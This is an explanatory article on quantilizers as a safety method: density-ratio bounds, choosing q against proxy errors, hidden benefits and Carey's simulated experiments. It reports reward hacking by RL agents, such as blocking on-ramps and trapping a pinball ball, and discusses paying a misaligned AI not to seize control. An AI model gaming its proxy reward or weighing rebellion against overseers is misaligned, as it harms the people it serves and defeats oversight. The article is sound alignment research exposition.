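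A quantilizer's designers don't face that uncertainty about the set, because the sampling rule keeps every density ratio within the cap. But Carey notes that a trained quantilizer learns from samples of human behavior, without access to γ itself, and only approximates the distribution Q. The guarantee applies to Q, so it may not hold for the trained agent if the approximation has errors.

Even with perfect sampling, the guarantee is only as good as the assumption about γ. If the base distribution's average cost is 50 instead of 0.65, a 0.1-quantilizer stays within the cap and may still have an average cost of 500. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post, gives a reason to expect a low cost when the actions come from a human teacher. Teachers may forget to penalize some possible failures, but they ought to remember the mistakes they often make themselves. A trader who regularly set off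 crashes should know to include crashes in the score. A trader who has never caused one might leave them out, but then crashes are also rare under γ. (Harmful events that γ leaves out altogether are a separate problem.)

In the CVaR calculation, the losses are fixed and the adversary changes the probabilities. Carey's version of the problem also has an adversary, but that adversary picks the hidden cost after the agent has committed to a distribution, as in the proof that the cap is necessary.

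### Why a quantilizer is not risk-averse

A risk-averse decision maker accepts a lower average result to reduce exposure to bad outcomes. Duchi and Namkoong note that minimizing the worst average loss over a set of distributions is a risk-averse version of minimizing the ordinary average. Using the same set as CVaR does not make a quantilizer risk-averse, because its proxy utility U(a) averages over everything that might follow from an action, and the quantilizer gives no extra weight to the bad outcomes in that average.

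Suppose an agent can take $60 for certain or an even chance of $100 or nothing, and its proxy utility is expected money. The gamble scores only 50, so the sure payment is both safer and better on average. Now suppose people take the gamble 90% of the time. With q = 0.25, the cap lets the quantilizer take the sure payment with probability at most 0.4, so it gambles with probability 0.6. The cap limits actions that are unusual under γ, whether they are risky or safe. A quantilizer based on cautious people would behave cautiously only because those people do.

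The cost bound also applies to an average, but it implies a limit on bad cases. The worst tenth of a 0.1-quantilizer's choices have a density ratio of at most 10 relative to the quantilizer, and therefore at most 100 relative to γ, so their average cost can't exceed the CVaR of c under γ at level 0.01. In the example with costs of 0, 10 and 100, that limit is 55, while the quantilizer's overall average cost is at most 6.5. Risk-averse operators may care more about the limit of 55.

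*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, instead recommends training AI systems so that extra resources add less to their utility the more they have. The recommended utility function has the form u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the system's wealth in dollars and 0.01 is one possible setting for the strength of its risk aversion. At that setting, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38 to a system that starts with nothing, so it would take a certain $40 over the gamble.

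The aim is to make it cheap to pay a misaligned system to cooperate. Suppose the system believes it has a 50% chance of seizing control of the universe's resources, and a 51% chance of being paid as promised if it cooperates. With the utility function above, an offer of about $394 is enough. A system that valued resources in proportion to their amount would need an offer of more than half of those resources, even if it fully trusted the promise.

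This system is still an expected utility maximizer, and its caution comes entirely from the shape of its utility function. A co-author of the proposal drew this contrast in reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter who brought up quantilizers. The co-author called the two ideas similar in spirit but considered training a quantilizer an open problem.

Their protections also fail under different conditions. The risk-averse system will rebel, whatever payment it is offered, if it thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than the payment is to be made. A quantilizer's probability of rebelling is at most 1/q times the probability under γ, however likely the rebellion is to succeed. But this protection requires a trusted base distribution and a system that actually samples from it, while the payment scheme is meant to work on systems whose goals have already gone wrong.

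Forethought also prefers its utility function to rank-dependent utility theory, in which the weight of an outcome depends on where it ranks from worst to best. CVaR is an extreme case because it gives equal weight to everything in the worst fraction q and none to the rest. At q = 0.5, an agent using CVaR would take a certain $1 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, since the worst half of the gamble pays nothing. At q = 0.9, it would value the same gamble at about $44 and turn down a certain $40.

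A quantilizer could use a risk-averse utility function as its proxy. It would then rank a certain $40 above the gamble, but it would still gamble some of the time if people rarely took the certain payment.

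## What errors is a quantilizer robust to, and which q is best?

The 1/q bound limits the harm for a given q but doesn't determine which q is best. Taylor answered that question in the second forum post by treating the proxy utility as an estimate of the true utility. If designers know the estimate's average error under γ but not which actions the errors affect, the agent with the highest guaranteed true utility is a quantilizer. The best q then depends on the average error and on how widely the proxy scores vary.

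### A game against the proxy's errors

Taylor's starting point was Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people optimize for it. The number of paperclips a factory makes is normally a fair guide to how useful the factory is to its owner. A factory that made an extremely large number of them would probably be bad for the owner. Taylor turns this into a game between the agent and an imagined adversary:

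1. The designers supply U, γ and an error budget k. The average absolute difference between U and the true utility, under γ, is at most k.
2. The agent picks a distribution P over actions.
3. The adversary, who knows P, picks any true utility function that stays within the budget.
4. The agent draws an action from P and receives its true utility.

The adversary never sets an action's true utility above its proxy utility, because that would use up budget and could only help the agent. So every error is an overestimate, which acts as a hidden cost c(a), as before.

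A hidden cost of c(a) on action a uses γ(a)c(a) of the budget and lowers the agent's average true utility by P(a)c(a). Each unit of budget spent there does P(a)/γ(a) units of damage, which is the action's density ratio. The adversary does best by spending the whole budget on the action with the highest ratio, so

guaranteed true utility = average U under P − k × (largest density ratio).

Among all distributions whose largest ratio is at most 1/q, the q-quantilizer has the highest average U. So the agent only has to compare quantilizers, and should choose the q that maximizes average U minus k/q. *When to use quantilization* credits this argument to Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who also has a version of it for sequential decisions.

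For the stock-market agent, the average hidden cost under γ is 2.6. If the designers know that figure and nothing else about the costs, they get these guarantees:

| q | Average proxy utility | k/q | Guaranteed true utility | Actual true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 12.4 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.4 | 14.5 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.25 | 17.2 | 10.4 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
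| 0.1 | 28 | 26 | 2 | 8.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 260 | −160 | −100 |

The best guarantee is at q = 0.4. With these particular costs, the quantilizers with q = 0.25 and q = 0.1 do just as well, but the designers can't know that in advance. Taylor also lets the agent do nothing, for a true utility of zero, so it acts only if the best guarantee is positive.

Taylor's adversary changes the objective, while the adversary in a CVaR calculation changes the probabilities. Both involve a cap on the density ratio because a limit on an average is dual to a limit on a maximum: the average of a product is at most the average of one factor times the maximum of the other. If the designers limited the mean-square error instead, the agent would have to limit the mean square of the density ratio.

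### Finding the threshold

Trying every q is easy with five plans, but the formula behind Rockafellar and Uryasev's method for minimizing CVaR gives the answer directly. Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, states it for losses, with 1 − α as the size of the tail. Applied to proxy utility, with E for an average under γ and (x)+ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, it becomes

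average of U's best fraction q = the minimum over t of t + E[(U − t)+]/q.

For any number t, every action's score is at most t + (U − t)+. The quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ, so its average score is at most t + E[(U − t)+]/q. This holds for every t, so the minimum of this bound over t is at least the quantilizer's average score. When t is the quantilizer's threshold, the bound equals the average, because the quantilizer takes no action that scores below t and makes every action that scores above t exactly 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. For the stock-market agent at q = 0.25, the threshold is 10 and E[(U − 10)+] is 1.8, which gives 10 + 1.8/0.25 = 17.2, as before.

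Subtracting k/q gives the guarantee:

guaranteed true utility at q = the minimum over t of t + (E[(U − t)+] − k)/q.

Now let t\* be the value of t that solves

E[(U − t\*)+] = k.

The left side is the average amount by which scores exceed t\*. It falls as t\* rises, so there is exactly one solution for any k above zero. At t = t\*, the second term of the guarantee is zero, so the expression equals t\* for every q. The minimum over t is therefore at most t\*, and no quantilizer can guarantee more than t\*. Let q\* be the base probability that U exceeds t\*. The q\*-quantilizer has t\* as a threshold, so the minimum is at t\* and the guarantee is exactly t\*.

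The adversary's best strategy confirms this. Suppose the adversary cuts the true utility of every action that scores above t\* down to t\* and leaves the rest unchanged. The average cut is E[(U − t\*)+], which is exactly k, so it is within the budget. No action then has a true utility above t\*, so no agent can get more than t\*. The q\*-quantilizer gets exactly t\*, because it only takes actions that the adversary has cut to that level.

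With the five stock-market plans and k = 2.6, t\* is 8. The adversary lowers the crash's score by 92, the research plan's by 12, and that of each plan scoring 10 by 2. Weighted by base probability, these cuts total 0.92 + 1.08 + 0.60 = 2.6. The plans that originally scored above 8 have a total base probability of 0.4, which is q\*.

When there are only a few actions, q\* increases in jumps as the budget grows. It is 0.01 for budgets below 0.8, then 0.1 up to 1.8, 0.4 up to 4.2 and 1 beyond that. Above a budget of 8.2, the guarantee is negative and the agent should do nothing.

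### A proxy spread evenly from 0 to 1

Suppose instead that the proxy utility is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under γ, and that k = 0.005. The average proxy utility of the best fraction q is 1 − q/2, so the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − 0.005/q.

| q | Average proxy utility | k/q | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.875 |
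| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.10 | 0.875 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | about −4 |

The threshold formula gives the same answer. E[(U − t)+] is (1 − t)²/2, which equals 0.005 when t = 0.9, and a tenth of the base distribution scores above 0.9, so q = 0.1. Lowering q to 0.01 removes the guarantee's entire advantage over imitation. Lowering it to 0.001 makes the guarantee far worse than imitation's and adds only 0.05 of proxy utility compared with q = 0.1.

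For any other error budget k up to 0.5, q\* is √(2k) and the guarantee is 1 − √(2k). Halving q\* therefore requires an error budget a quarter as large. To justify 10 bits of selection, or q = 1/1,024, the proxy's average error would have to be about one two-millionth of its range.

Underestimating k leads designers to choose too small a q. If the real average error is 0.05 instead of 0.005, the best choice is q = 0.32, with a guarantee of 0.68. Designers who chose q = 0.1 would have a guarantee of only 0.45, no better than if they had imitated γ.

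The best q depends on the shape of U as well as the budget. *When to use quantilization* argues that imitation is best for many proxies, because an agent gains little by moving away from γ when the proxy is flat. In the formula, q\* is 1 whenever k is at least the gap between the average score and the lowest score. Quantilizing helps when some fairly common actions score much better than average. The post nearly rules out pure optimization for any k above zero, since average proxy utility would have to rise faster than 1/q as q shrinks. That is right when actions vary continuously, but with a short list of actions, the top one may be common enough to give the maximizer the best guarantee, as in the stock-market example for budgets below 0.8.

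Carey compared several values of q on three tasks. In the first, a driving task, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right, but the real goal was to reach the finish quickly. In the second, the proxy rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, but the real goal was to stay up and travel far. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers didn't want. Reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a reward signal, exploited the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than these agents.

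The comparison with imitation was less favorable. In the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better than the imitator, while those with larger q barely improved on it. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. These results are only weak evidence about the formula, because the trained agents were approximations and only the pinball task met the guarantee's assumption that hidden effects are never good.

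### Getting q from a generalization bound

Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, proposed choosing q from a generalization bound, which is an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new examples from the same source as its training data. Designers can get a bound by testing the model on examples kept out of training and adding a margin for sampling error. They can also derive one from theory, but such bounds are often loose. Gillen cites a bound of about 16% for a handwritten-digit classifier whose real error was estimated at 1.8%.

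In Gillen's version, the agent has a probability distribution over the true utility of each policy, instead of a single score. The generalization bound limits the average surprise of the true utilities under γ. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability density the agent assigned to the true value. The adversary can pick any utility function within this limit, and the agent picks the distribution over policies that does best in the worst case.

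Gillen numerically solved toy problems with 40 policies. If q is defined as 1 divided by the largest density ratio, the examples had q values of 0.63, 0.36, 0.1 and 0.02. The agent selected harder, meaning with a lower q, when it had better information. Some solutions were quantilizers or close to it. In others, the agent left out the policies with the highest estimated utility.

This can happen because the two games limit the adversary's errors differently. In Taylor's game, lowering an action's true utility by one unit counts against the limit in proportion to the action's base probability. In Gillen's, errors count for little where the agent's estimate is uncertain. The highest-scoring policies are often unusual ones that the agent has little data about, so the adversary can make them much worse without using much of its limit.

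Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent's beliefs about each policy follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation w. The agent's best density ratio is then proportional to (m − t)/w² for policies whose mean is above some threshold t, and zero for the rest. For example, one policy might have a mean 0.4 above t and a standard deviation of 0.4, and a second might have a mean 0.2 above t and a standard deviation of 0.1. The first has the higher mean, but the agent gives it only an eighth of the second's density ratio. The earlier suggestion to sample from the 85th to the 95th percentile makes sense under conditions like these, but not in Taylor's game.

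Gillen sees a practical advantage in deriving q from theory, because developers may be less tempted to adjust it by hand. But the agent then needs very accurate knowledge of the true utility before it can select hard. Gillen expects this to severely limit the agent's capabilities until methods for learning human values improve.

### Penalties and adversaries

In Taylor's game, the agent ends up maximizing an average score minus a penalty of k times the largest density ratio. Researchers often add similar penalties, called regularizers, when they train agents by reinforcement learning, to keep the trained policy close to a reference policy. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows more generally that maximizing reward minus a convex penalty is equivalent to a game in which an adversary changes the rewards within a limited set determined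 by the penalty.

A common choice of penalty is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio under the new distribution. Suppose an agent maximizes average reward minus 1/β times its KL divergence from γ. The corresponding adversary can lower the reward of each action by an amount Δ(a), as long as

Σ γ(a) × exp(β × Δ(a)) ≤ 1.

To lower one action's reward, the adversary must raise another's. In one example from Brekelmans and colleagues, two actions have rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, and the reference policy takes each half the time. With β = 1, the agent takes the better action with probability 0.57. The worst the adversary can do is lower that action's reward by 0.14 and raise the other's by 0.16, which brings both to about 0.96 and leaves the agent indifferent between them.

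The quantilizer's adversary also makes the agent indifferent, by cutting every score above t\* down to t\*. In both games, the agent spreads its choices because concentrating them further would let the adversary do more harm.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, begin with the adversary and work out the penalty. They assume that the true reward has a known correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. Measured in standard deviations of the true reward, the guaranteed improvement over the reference policy is

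r × A − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − A²).

Here A is the average proxy reward under the new policy, with the proxy reward rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. χ² (chi-squared) is the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1, also under the reference policy. The penalty disappears when the correlation is perfect and grows as the correlation weakens.

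An agent with this objective is generally not a quantilizer, because its penalty depends on all the density ratios and not only the largest. In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues found that agents trained this way had better worst-case rewards than agents trained with an earlier chi-squared penalty. They also did better on average, and more consistently, across a wide range of correlations. A quantilizer is therefore the best response when designers know only the average absolute error. If they know something different about the errors, another distribution may have a better guarantee.

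### Limited capability without an adversary

Moderate selection keeps its advantage even when the true utility isn't chosen adversarially. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, treat the true reward and the environment as random and analyze average results. In their model, the designer gives the agent a proxy reward that depends only on outcomes and contains a limited number of bits about the true reward.

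The baseline for judging the agent is the best policy anyone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the true reward. Such a policy is useless but mostly harmless. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, would probably fall over and stay there, whereas a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to suit that goal.

The paper's first theorem concerns an agent that maximizes the proxy with full knowledge of its environment. Under the theorem's conditions, the agent's average true reward falls below a safety threshold unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information. The designer has to identify safe outcomes, and alternatives for every case in which the agent can't achieve them. For a coding agent that maintains software, the paper suggests that this could take millions or billions of terabytes. The theorem assumes that the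 rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about the others. A second version allows the agent to generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

The paper then limits how hard the agent optimizes, using a KL penalty that keeps it close to the uninformed policies. Marklund and colleagues prove "Goldilocks' Law": however few bits the designer can send, some proxy within that limit, optimized to some degree, gives a higher average true reward than the uninformed baseline. The only condition is that the equally good uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they actually turn out.

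At very low pressure, the agent shifts a little probability towards the policies that the proxy favors, and true reward changes in proportion to the covariance between proxy and true reward among the baseline policies. This covariance is positive for a suitable proxy, so true reward rises at first. More pressure eventually moves the agent to policies where the positive relationship between proxy and true reward no longer holds.

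As in the uniform example, a moderate amount of selection can beat both extremes. But the theorem only shows that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. It doesn't give a method for finding them, and the improvement could be very small.

### Is worst-case error the right model?

Choosing q for the worst case loses utility if the real errors are less harmful. If the hidden cost in the uniform example is independent of the proxy score under γ, it averages 0.005 for every q. The true utility is then 0.945 at q = 0.1, which has the best worst-case guarantee, and 0.99 at q = 0.01.

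A known limit on the harm any single action can do also changes which q is best. If the designers know that no action hides a cost of more than 0.05, a maximizer guarantees 0.95, more than the 0.9 from quantilizing. A limit of 0.1 or more doesn't raise the best guarantee, because the adversary only has to hide a cost of 0.1 in one action to bring the best score down from 1 to 0.9. The case for quantilizing is therefore strongest when a single action could do much more harm than its extra proxy utility is worth.

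The effect of an error can also depend on how the agent learns. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on policy gradient training, which raises the probability of outputs that earn more than the current average. An overrated bad output can do harm even if its score is too low to make it the final choice. If the model already produces it more often than the best output, a mediocre score can keep the model's behavior close to it and slow learning. By the same reasoning, a proxy that underrates such an output could speed up learning. Taylor's game leaves out these effects because the agent chooses its distribution in a single step.

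The usual argument for assuming the worst case is that optimization selects for errors. An agent that ranks actions by U ranks them by true utility plus error, so it favors large overestimates even though nobody put them there on purpose. The adversary is a simple model of this process. Gillen has offered this argument but isn't satisfied with it, because under slightly different assumptions it should be fine to take the 99th-percentile action every time, without randomizing.

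A team that Gillen organized studied what an agent should do if it knows the probability distribution of the errors. In one of their simulations, errors averaged zero, but some actions had much larger errors than others. Very high proxy scores came mostly from actions with large errors, so they were weak evidence of true utility, and actions with moderate scores were better on average. An agent with correct beliefs would account for this and take the action with the highest expected true utility. The team concluded that Goodhart's law causes no systematic disappointment for such an agent.

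However, real agents have to estimate those beliefs, and the right choice can be very sensitive to mistakes about rare, large errors. The problem returned when the agent's beliefs were only approximate. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on what designers can know. Using the worst case ignores any good evidence they have about how errors are distributed among high-scoring actions, but they have little else to rely on if their evidence covers only ordinary actions, which is what a trusted base distribution supplies.

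Even then, they need a trustworthy value for k. A discussion of *When to use quantilization* includes the example of a school that picks teachers at random from those whose students' test scores pass a threshold. This works well if the amount of teaching to the test is fixed and limited. But if teachers respond by exploiting the tests as far as they can, the average error in the scores has no fixed limit, and an estimate made beforehand is no longer valid.

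The estimate can also be wrong because the worst errors are too rare to show up in a sample. In the uniform example, the whole budget of 0.005 could come from one action in a million with a hidden cost of 5,000. A sample of 1,000 actions would miss it about 99.9% of the time. If the designers concluded from the sample that k was 0.000005, the formula would give them q = 0.003 and a supposed guarantee of 0.997. With the real k, the guarantee at that q is about −0.6.

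## What if unmeasured effects can be good as well as bad?

The 1/q bound can fail when some actions have hidden benefits. If large harms and benefits cancel out under the base distribution, the average hidden cost is close to zero, and so is the bound, which is 1/q times that average, but a quantilizer may still pick mostly harmful actions. Any guarantee then depends on what the designers know about the hidden effects besides their average.

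### How selection can undo a balance

Suppose an agent can word an email in a friendly or a plain way, and people use each wording half the time. The proxy measures only reply speed, and the friendly wording gets a slightly quicker reply. Through a long chain of later events, the friendly wording also does 1,000 units of harm, while the plain one does 1,000 units of good.

| Wording | γ | Proxy utility U | Hidden cost c |
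|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.5 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Plain | 0.5 | 0 | −1,000 |

The average hidden cost under γ is zero, so if the 1/q bound held, the quantilizer's average cost would be zero or less for every q. But a 0.5-quantilizer always sends the friendly email, which has a cost of 1,000. Even a 0.8-quantilizer sends it 62.5% of the time, and its average cost is 250.

The proof fails because of the plain email. Its benefit lowers the average cost under γ by 500, but the 0.5-quantilizer never sends it and so loses that benefit. The rejection-sampling proof relied on the remainder's average cost not being negative, but here the remainder contains all the good that offset the harm under γ.

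Taylor raised this problem in the first forum post on quantilizers. Small events can have large and distant consequences, so most ordinary actions might turn out either very good or very bad. A superintelligent system might be able to predict which, and a quantilizer could then keep most of the expected harm of ordinary behavior and lose the expected benefit. MIRI lists this problem among the known weaknesses of quantilizers.

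The balance holds if the proxy's ranking is unrelated to the hidden effects, because the top-scoring actions then have the same mix of harm and benefit as the rest. A connection is more likely when the agent can foresee distant consequences, because it then ranks actions partly by those consequences. A person picks the friendly wording to be polite, but an agent might pick it because it sets off a chain of events that ends in a large profit, and such events may also do large harm.

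### Carey's robust reward problem

Carey studied what an agent can guarantee under different assumptions about hidden effects. In this "robust reward problem", true utility is the proxy utility plus an unknown implicit reward, which is the hidden cost with its sign reversed. The agent knows the proxy and has demonstrations from γ. It also knows that the average hidden cost under γ is at most k, where benefits count as negative costs. It picks a distribution P, and an adversary then picks the worst hidden cost that fits these facts. Carey found that the best choice for the agent depends on how good or bad the hidden effect of a single action can be:

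| What the designers know | Best choice | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|
| No action has a hidden benefit above b | A quantilizer | average U − k/q − (1/q − 1) × b |
| No action has a hidden cost above h | The maximizer or the imitator | highest U − h, or average U under γ − k |
| Neither limit | The imitator | average U under γ − k |

The guarantee with a limit on hidden benefits follows from the cap on the density ratio. The trick is to add b to every proxy score. True utility stays the same, so each hidden cost also rises by b, and none of them is now negative. As Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out, adding a constant to a score doesn't change how it ranks outputs, so the quantilizer doesn't change either. The average of the raised costs under γ is at most k + b, and the ordinary 1/q bound gives

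average of (c + b) under Q ≤ (k + b)/q.

Subtracting b from both sides gives

average hidden cost under Q ≤ k/q + (1/q − 1) × b.

For the two emails, k is 0 and b is 1,000, so the limit is 1,000 at q = 0.5 and 250 at q = 0.8. These limits equal the costs found above.

The same shift shows that no other agent has a better guarantee. With the raised scores, the problem becomes Taylor's game with an error budget of k + b, and a quantilizer is the best player of that game. The larger budget calls for a larger q. In the earlier example, the proxy is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and k is 0.005:

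| Largest hidden benefit b | Best q | Best guarantee | Guarantee at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.56 | −0.90 |
| 0.495 | 1 | 0.495 | about −3.6 |

Hidden benefits of up to a twentieth of the proxy's range are enough to halve the guarantee at q = 0.1. Once they can reach about half the range, the best quantilizer is the imitator (q = 1).

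### Limits on harm, or no limits at all

Suppose the designers know a limit on the hidden harm of each action but not on the hidden benefit. In the stock-market example, k is 2.6, and suppose no plan's hidden harm exceeds 200. The imitator then guarantees 5.6, the maximizer −100, and the 0.25-quantilizer −182.8, which is the worst of the three.

The adversary gets this result by giving every plan except government bonds a hidden cost of 200, and bonds a hidden benefit of 129. The average cost under γ is then 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 129 = 2.6, as required. The quantilizer never buys bonds, so its hidden cost is always 200.

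Carey's proof extends this strategy to any distribution P. Let λ be P's smallest density ratio. P is then a mixture that follows γ with probability λ and otherwise follows some distribution S, and S never takes the action with the smallest ratio. The adversary gives that action a benefit and every other action the full cost h, with the benefit just large enough to keep the average under γ at k. The average hidden cost under P is then

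λk + (1 − λ)h.

P's guarantee is therefore no better than a weighted average of the imitator's guarantee and the maximizer's, so it can't beat the better of the two. Here, a floor on an agent's density ratios protects it by preserving its share of any hidden benefit. A quantilizer that discards even one action has a floor of zero, so it is exposed to the full cost h, like the maximizer, but scores no higher than the maximizer on the proxy. With these five plans, the maximizer has the best guarantee if h is below 94.4, and the imitator does otherwise.

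If neither harm nor benefit has a limit, every agent except the imitator can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose the friendly email has a hidden cost of a million units and the alternative has a hidden benefit of the same size. These cancel under γ, which sends the friendly email 50% of the time, but an agent that sends it 51% of the time has an average cost of 20,000. Larger effects would raise that cost further. The adversary can do this to any agent that departs from γ, because such an agent takes some action more often than γ does and another less often.

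Neither limit is easy to defend for an agent that acts freely in the world, since it could do enormous good or harm. A limit on hidden benefits is more plausible for a narrow task, if people have written down most of what they value and a small improvement on human performance is enough. But the agent must not crowd out rare benefits that nobody thought to score. Suppose a laboratory makes an unplanned discovery worth 10,000 on one day in a thousand. A quantilizer that ranks days by the number of tests completed might never choose the kind of day that leads to discoveries. With b = 10,000 and k = 0, the limit on its hidden cost at q = 0.5 is 10,000 per day.

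### Why Taylor's game gives a different answer

Taylor's game also allows errors in both directions, but a quantilizer always has the best guarantee there. The two results are consistent because they assume limits on different averages. Carey limits the average signed error, so the adversary can do more harm on one action by adding a benefit on another. Taylor limits the average absolute error, so a benefit counts toward the limit just as harm does, and the adversary has no reason to include any.

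For the two emails, the average signed error is 0, but the average absolute error is 1,000. Taylor's limit for a 0.5-quantilizer is therefore 2,000, and the actual cost of 1,000 is well within it.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* finds that an output whose proxy reward is below the model's initial average generally doesn't become more likely during policy gradient training, so an error in that reward usually does little damage. The exception is the output with the highest true reward, and a large hidden benefit can make an underrated output the best one. In the adversary's version of the stock market, bonds have a true utility of 133, far above every other plan, but the quantilizer drops them because their proxy score is only 4.

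### What CVaR still guarantees

CVaR is still an upper bound on the quantilizer's average cost when costs can be negative. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) defines CVaR for any real-valued quantity, and the quantilizer is still one of the distributions over which CVaR takes the worst average. But CVaR can now exceed 1/q times the mean, so that step of the earlier argument fails.

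The threshold formula supplies a replacement. Applied to the hidden cost, it is

CVaR of c = the minimum over t of t + E[(c − t)+]/q,

which Mulumudi and colleagues also state for losses of either sign. Since CVaR is the minimum, any choice of t gives an upper limit. Choosing t = 0 gives

average hidden cost under Q ≤ CVaR of c under γ ≤ E[max(c, 0)]/q.

Designers therefore need to know E[max(c, 0)], the average harm under γ when every benefit counts as zero. For the two emails it is 500, so the limit is 1,000 at q = 0.5 and 625 at q = 0.8. The CVaR at q = 0.8 is only 250, because the worst 80% of emails includes some of the plain ones.

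The mean can be badly misleading here. If the plain email did a million units of good instead of 1,000, the average hidden cost under γ would be −499,500, and people's emails would look extremely beneficial. The 0.5-quantilizer's hidden cost and the CVaR would both still be 1,000. The adversary gives zero weight to losses below a threshold, as in the formula in *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (2021), so even a very large benefit there can't offset any harm.

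In the laboratory example, no day has any hidden harm, so E[max(c, 0)] is zero and the quantilizer's hidden cost can't be above zero. The limit based on b allowed a cost of up to 10,000. The quantilizer could still lose the discoveries, which are worth an average of 10 per day under γ.

Taylor's forum post suggests a cost function of this form, which measures how much worse an action is than doing nothing and equals zero if the action is better. Every cost is then non-negative, so the 1/q bound applies, but designers need a limit on the average harm people do, without subtracting the good. If ordinary actions often have huge effects in both directions, that average is huge too. Designers also can't work out the average harm from people's overall results. Two groups of people could both have an average hidden effect of zero, even if one group's actions have no hidden effects and the other's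 do great harm and great good in equal measure.

### Using the spread of the errors

Designers may know how much the hidden cost varies under γ. Wahi recommends comparing the gap between proxy and true reward under the original policy and after optimization, to separate initial errors from those that optimization has amplified. For a quantilizer, the change in this gap equals the covariance, under γ, between the density ratio and the hidden cost. The change is positive if the quantilizer favors costly actions.

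A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The density ratio of a quantilizer has a standard deviation of at most √(1/q − 1), so if σ is the standard deviation of the hidden cost under γ,

average hidden cost under Q ≤ average hidden cost under γ + σ × √(1/q − 1).

Costs can have either sign in this bound. For the two emails, σ is 1,000, so the bound at q = 0.5 is 0 + 1,000 × 1, which is again exactly right. At q = 0.01, this bound multiplies σ by about 10, while the multiplier in the ordinary bound is 100. But rare and extreme effects make σ very large, and a sample of ordinary actions may miss them.

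A known correlation between the proxy and the true reward gives a similar guarantee. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under a base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, which correlate when people drive normally. An agent that optimized speed learned to block on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Its true reward was about 25 times worse than the base policy's.

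Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward relative to the base policy. The bound is positive when

A > √((1 − r²) × χ²),

where A, r and χ² have the same meanings as in the formula from Liu and colleagues in the previous section. That formula gives a different figure for the guaranteed improvement, but it is positive under exactly the same condition.

For a quantilizer whose proxy is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the condition becomes 3q(1 − q) > 1 − r². At q = 0.5, the quantilizer is then certain to improve on imitation if the correlation r is above 0.5. At q = 0.1, r must be above 0.85, and at q = 0.01, above 0.985. So an agent other than the imitator can have a guarantee even without a limit on how much harm or good each action can do, but strong selection requires a very accurate proxy.

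### Results in three simulated tasks

Carey's experiments, published in 2019, used neural networks that were small even then. They included two tasks where the hidden effect could be good or bad and one where it could only be bad.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right at each step | −1 for each step taken |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time spent up plus distance travelled |
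| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

Carey played all the Mountain Car runs by hand and shared the Hopper runs with a student volunteer. (The counts given for the two players add up to 3,735, which is 100 fewer than the stated total.) The pinball runs came from a public collection of recorded games. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the runs by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a network to copy the players' moves in those runs. The imitator learned from all the runs, and a reinforcement learning agent maximized the proxy directly. The results cover five random seeds for each method.

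The proxy maximizer in Mountain Car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, and the one in Hopper leaned forward until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the proxy maximizers in all three tasks but clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper, at q = 0.01. That setting is outside the range of 0.125 to 0.5 that Carey gives in describing the methods.

The quantilizer theorem, which applied only to Video Pinball, limits how much a quantilizer can lose but doesn't guarantee any gain. The proxy reward rose as q fell in Mountain Car and Hopper, but it showed no clear trend in Video Pinball, where copying the top-scoring games didn't reliably produce higher scores. This may be partly because there were few demonstrations, since the top 1% of the pinball runs is only about four games.

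Hopper had no such guarantee, but forward lean correlated with true performance among the human runs. The top 1%, about 38 runs, therefore reflected better play as well as more lean. The quantilizer's success in Hopper supports choosing a proxy that tracks the true goal across ordinary behavior more than it supports the 1/q bound.

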